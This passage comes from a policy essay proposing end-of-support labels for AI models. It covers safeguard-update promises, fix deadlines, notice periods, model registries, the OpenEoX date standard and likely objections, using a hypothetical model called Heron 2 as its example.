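A regulator would find it hard to check whether the developer was updating the safeguards. A month without an update could mean that nobody reported a weakness, or that nobody was working on the model. The developer could instead promise that whenever it improves the filters on its newest model, it will make the same improvement to Heron 2 if it works there. This would be easier to test, because the regulator could try recently published attacks on both models. If an attack succeeded in 2% of attempts on the newest model and 40% on Heron 2, Heron 2 may just be a weaker model, but the developer would have to show that it had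 updated the filters.

The regulator needs to know when the 30 days start for each serious report. Researchers could send the regulator a copy of each report, or the regulator could submit test reports of its own. The rule would also have to define "serious". The definition could draw on the code's list of incidents, which includes deaths, serious damage to property and serious cybersecurity breaches, and add weaknesses that expose private data.

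On the label, the developer promises "protection" because it may be able to block an attack with a filter long before it can train a better model. To judge whether the protection works, the regulator would need a common test that sets limits on both mistaken refusals and successful attacks, including close variations on the reported attack.

The 30-day deadline fits well with the code's rules on publication. Developers that sign the code must, with some exceptions, give outside evaluators access to their most advanced models. Developers can delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless there is an exceptional reason. A developer that provides protection within 30 calendar days will have it in place before that delay ends. If a developer instead promises protection within 90 days, an evaluator could publish the attack about seven weeks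 before the deadline.

The notice period is the easiest promise to check, because the regulator only has to compare the date of the notice with the date the model became unavailable. The rule needs an exception for emergencies, because the code requires signatories to restrict or withdraw a model when that is necessary to keep its risks acceptable. But a developer could misuse the exception to save money, so any developer that uses it should have to tell the regulator what the emergency was. OpenAI did not say whether its own exception covered the short notice for GPT-4o.

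For downloaded copies, a regulator can check only whether the developer has published safer versions. It can't find out how many people have installed them. The label therefore warns users that the developer has no control over their copies.

### Keeping a record of the promises

A developer could quietly change the label on its website, so somebody has to keep the original. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of advanced AI models, which could store it. Developers would register a model before releasing it and check the entry twice a year. Governments could fine non-compliant developers a percentage of their turnover, and businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it.

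The information McKernon and colleagues would collect includes a model's size, training data, test results and a summary of how the developer monitors it after release. It does not include a support end date, but a government could add one. They would also let developers update entries for only their most capable models. That would reduce paperwork, but older versions are the most likely to lose support, so their labels would need to stay on the register until those versions are retired.

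Adding the label to the code's documentation form might be quicker than creating a register. Developers are already supposed to give the relevant parts of the form to companies that build on their models, without waiting for a request. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in July 2027. But the code only encourages developers to publish the form's contents, so reviewers and comparison sites might never see the dates. A developer that didn't want to state the dates could also decline to sign the code.

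### Dates that software can read

Large companies may use dozens of models and thousands of other software products, too many for staff to check every label by hand. The standards organisation OASIS Open is developing OpenEoX, a standard format for end-of-support dates that software can read. *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (OASIS Open, 2025) lists Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat among OpenEoX's supporters.

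Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, list four dates that OpenEoX defines. They can be matched to a hosted model as follows:

| OpenEoX date | Closest equivalent for a hosted model | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General availability | Release date | 1 March 2027 |
| End of sales | Last day for new customers to start using it | Not on the label |
| End of security support | Support end date | 1 June 2028 |
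| End of life | Retirement date | 1 September 2028 at the earliest |

OpenEoX already separates the end of security support from the end of the product's life, which AI developers' lifecycle policies generally do not. A completed OpenEoX record for Heron 2 would show its three months without updates. The "end of sales" date would also be useful, since Microsoft stops accepting new customers for a model months before retiring it.

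According to Harband and Roguski, the format can give different dates for different regions and for standard and extended support. AWS would need both distinctions for Claude Sonnet 3, which it kept in Canada after withdrawing it elsewhere. None of the format's four dates covers fix time, so developers would have to publish that separately or OASIS would have to add it to the format.

The OpenEoX format was still a draft in spring 2026. *Motion for #176* (Hagen, 2026) proposed that the committee prepare a draft of version 1.0 for publication, and a member from Germany's cybersecurity agency seconded it. *CISA Urges OpenEoX Adoption for EOS Device Tracking* (Smith, 2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had already recommended the format for tracking unsupported devices at the edge of a network. The format is mainly for ordinary software and hardware, but CyberMaterial reports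 that its developers suggest it could also cover AI models. In OASIS Open's announcement, Microsoft executive Brendan Burns called standard end-of-support information "especially important for developing and deploying AI systems securely".

### How developers might respond

No government has tried such a label with AI developers, so any prediction has to rely on the developers' incentives and on what device makers have done.

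Developers might lengthen support for safeguards without keeping models available longer. If the same filters protect several models, updating them for one more version may cost far less than keeping that version available. Heron 2's developer might decide that three months without updates looks bad and move the support end date from June to September. A business customer would gain three months of fixes, but Heron 2 would still retire after 18 months.

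A cautious developer might instead promise as little as it can, as Hisense may have done with its televisions. If it expects to support a model for 20 months, it might state 12 so that it can stop at any time after the first year.

A rule could make short promises less attractive by requiring developers to disclose how long they supported earlier models. A label with a 12-month minimum might show that the developer's last three models got updates for 19, 22 and 17 months. Customers could then see that the minimum was cautious, and a developer that always stopped at its minimum would look worse than one that usually continued. The rule should also let developers extend a date at any time.

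Some developers would probably use vague wording, as some device makers did. A sentence such as "we update our safeguards as appropriate" commits a company to nothing. Requiring a calendar date or the word "none" would prevent this for the support end date. Developers could still argue over whether a report was serious or whether an attack was a close variation on one they had already blocked.

Exempting preview models from the rule would give developers a reason to call more models previews. A developer could sell a model as a preview for nine months, replace it with another preview and never publish a support end date. A safer rule would require a label on every model that customers pay to use, and let developers write "none" for real experiments. Businesses could then decide whether to build anything important on those models.

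Developers could also move customers from dated versions to aliases. A developer might truthfully promise on an alias's label to update safeguards indefinitely, because it can keep pointing the name to a newer model. Many customers would be safer, but a hospital needs the version it has checked to stay the same. A rule should therefore require developers to label each version behind an alias separately and to state how much notice they give before switching. The rule could not easily stop a developer from abolishing dated versions.

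Developers seem most likely to respond by promising short support periods and moving to aliases, because these options cost them the least. Longer support is more plausible where large business customers ask for it.

### Objections to a rule for AI

A developer that replaces its models within about a year has a good argument against copying the EU's five-year minimum. Someone buying a camera needs to know whether it will be safe in 2032, but few companies will want a 2026 model by then. The developer might also object to disclosing support end dates, but fast replacement is a weaker argument against disclosure because a short support period can still surprise a customer. A hospital that spends four months checking Heron 2 and starts using it in July 2027 has 11 months before the safeguards stop improving. If it starts the checks six months later, it has only five months.

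A more serious worry is that long support could keep less safe models in use. Newer models often resist attacks better, and a distant support end date may encourage customers to delay switching. But better filters can remove much of an old model's disadvantage, at least against some attacks, though they can't give it everything the newer model learned in training. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards cut the gap between Sonnet 4 and the newer Opus 4.5 from 3.1 percentage points to 0.6.

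Customers can also stay on old models when nobody has promised them fixes, as with Claude 2.0 and 2.1. A clear end date would give them a reason to leave, and a bank could forbid its staff to use any model past that date. A rule that forced developers to support old models for several years would be much more likely to keep customers on them, as critics fear.

Publishing the dates could also help attackers. Someone who found a way around Heron 2's filters in May 2028 could wait to use it until 2 June, when the developer's promise of updates would have ended. The promise to act on reports within 30 days is less useful to an attacker, because the 30 days don't start until somebody reports the weakness. Keeping the support end date secret would give only limited protection, since attackers can test whether old methods still work, and customers would not know when to switch. Updating the safeguards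 until the model retires would protect users better, because there would be no unsupported period for attackers to wait for. Labels also don't need to describe unfixed weaknesses. The code already lets developers remove details from their public safety summaries if publishing them would weaken the safeguards.

Small developers would find some of these promises harder to keep than others. A company with six employees can quickly put a date on a label, but it may not have anyone available to answer a serious report over the holidays. A disclosure rule would let it promise a longer fix time or none at all, though it might then lose customers to larger competitors. If it has adapted another company's model, it also depends on that company for some repairs, much as a camera maker depends on its chip supplier. The documentation form already calls for the original model's name, so the label could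 also give the original developer's support end date.

Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but a company's size is a poor guide to how many people depend on its model. The chairs of the code's safety chapter expected the rules for the most advanced models to apply to only about five to 15 companies. Limiting the label to those companies would spare small developers the cost, but it would also exempt a small company's cheap model even if thousands of websites used it through a plugin. Those websites may be the least able to find out when the model will stop getting fixes.
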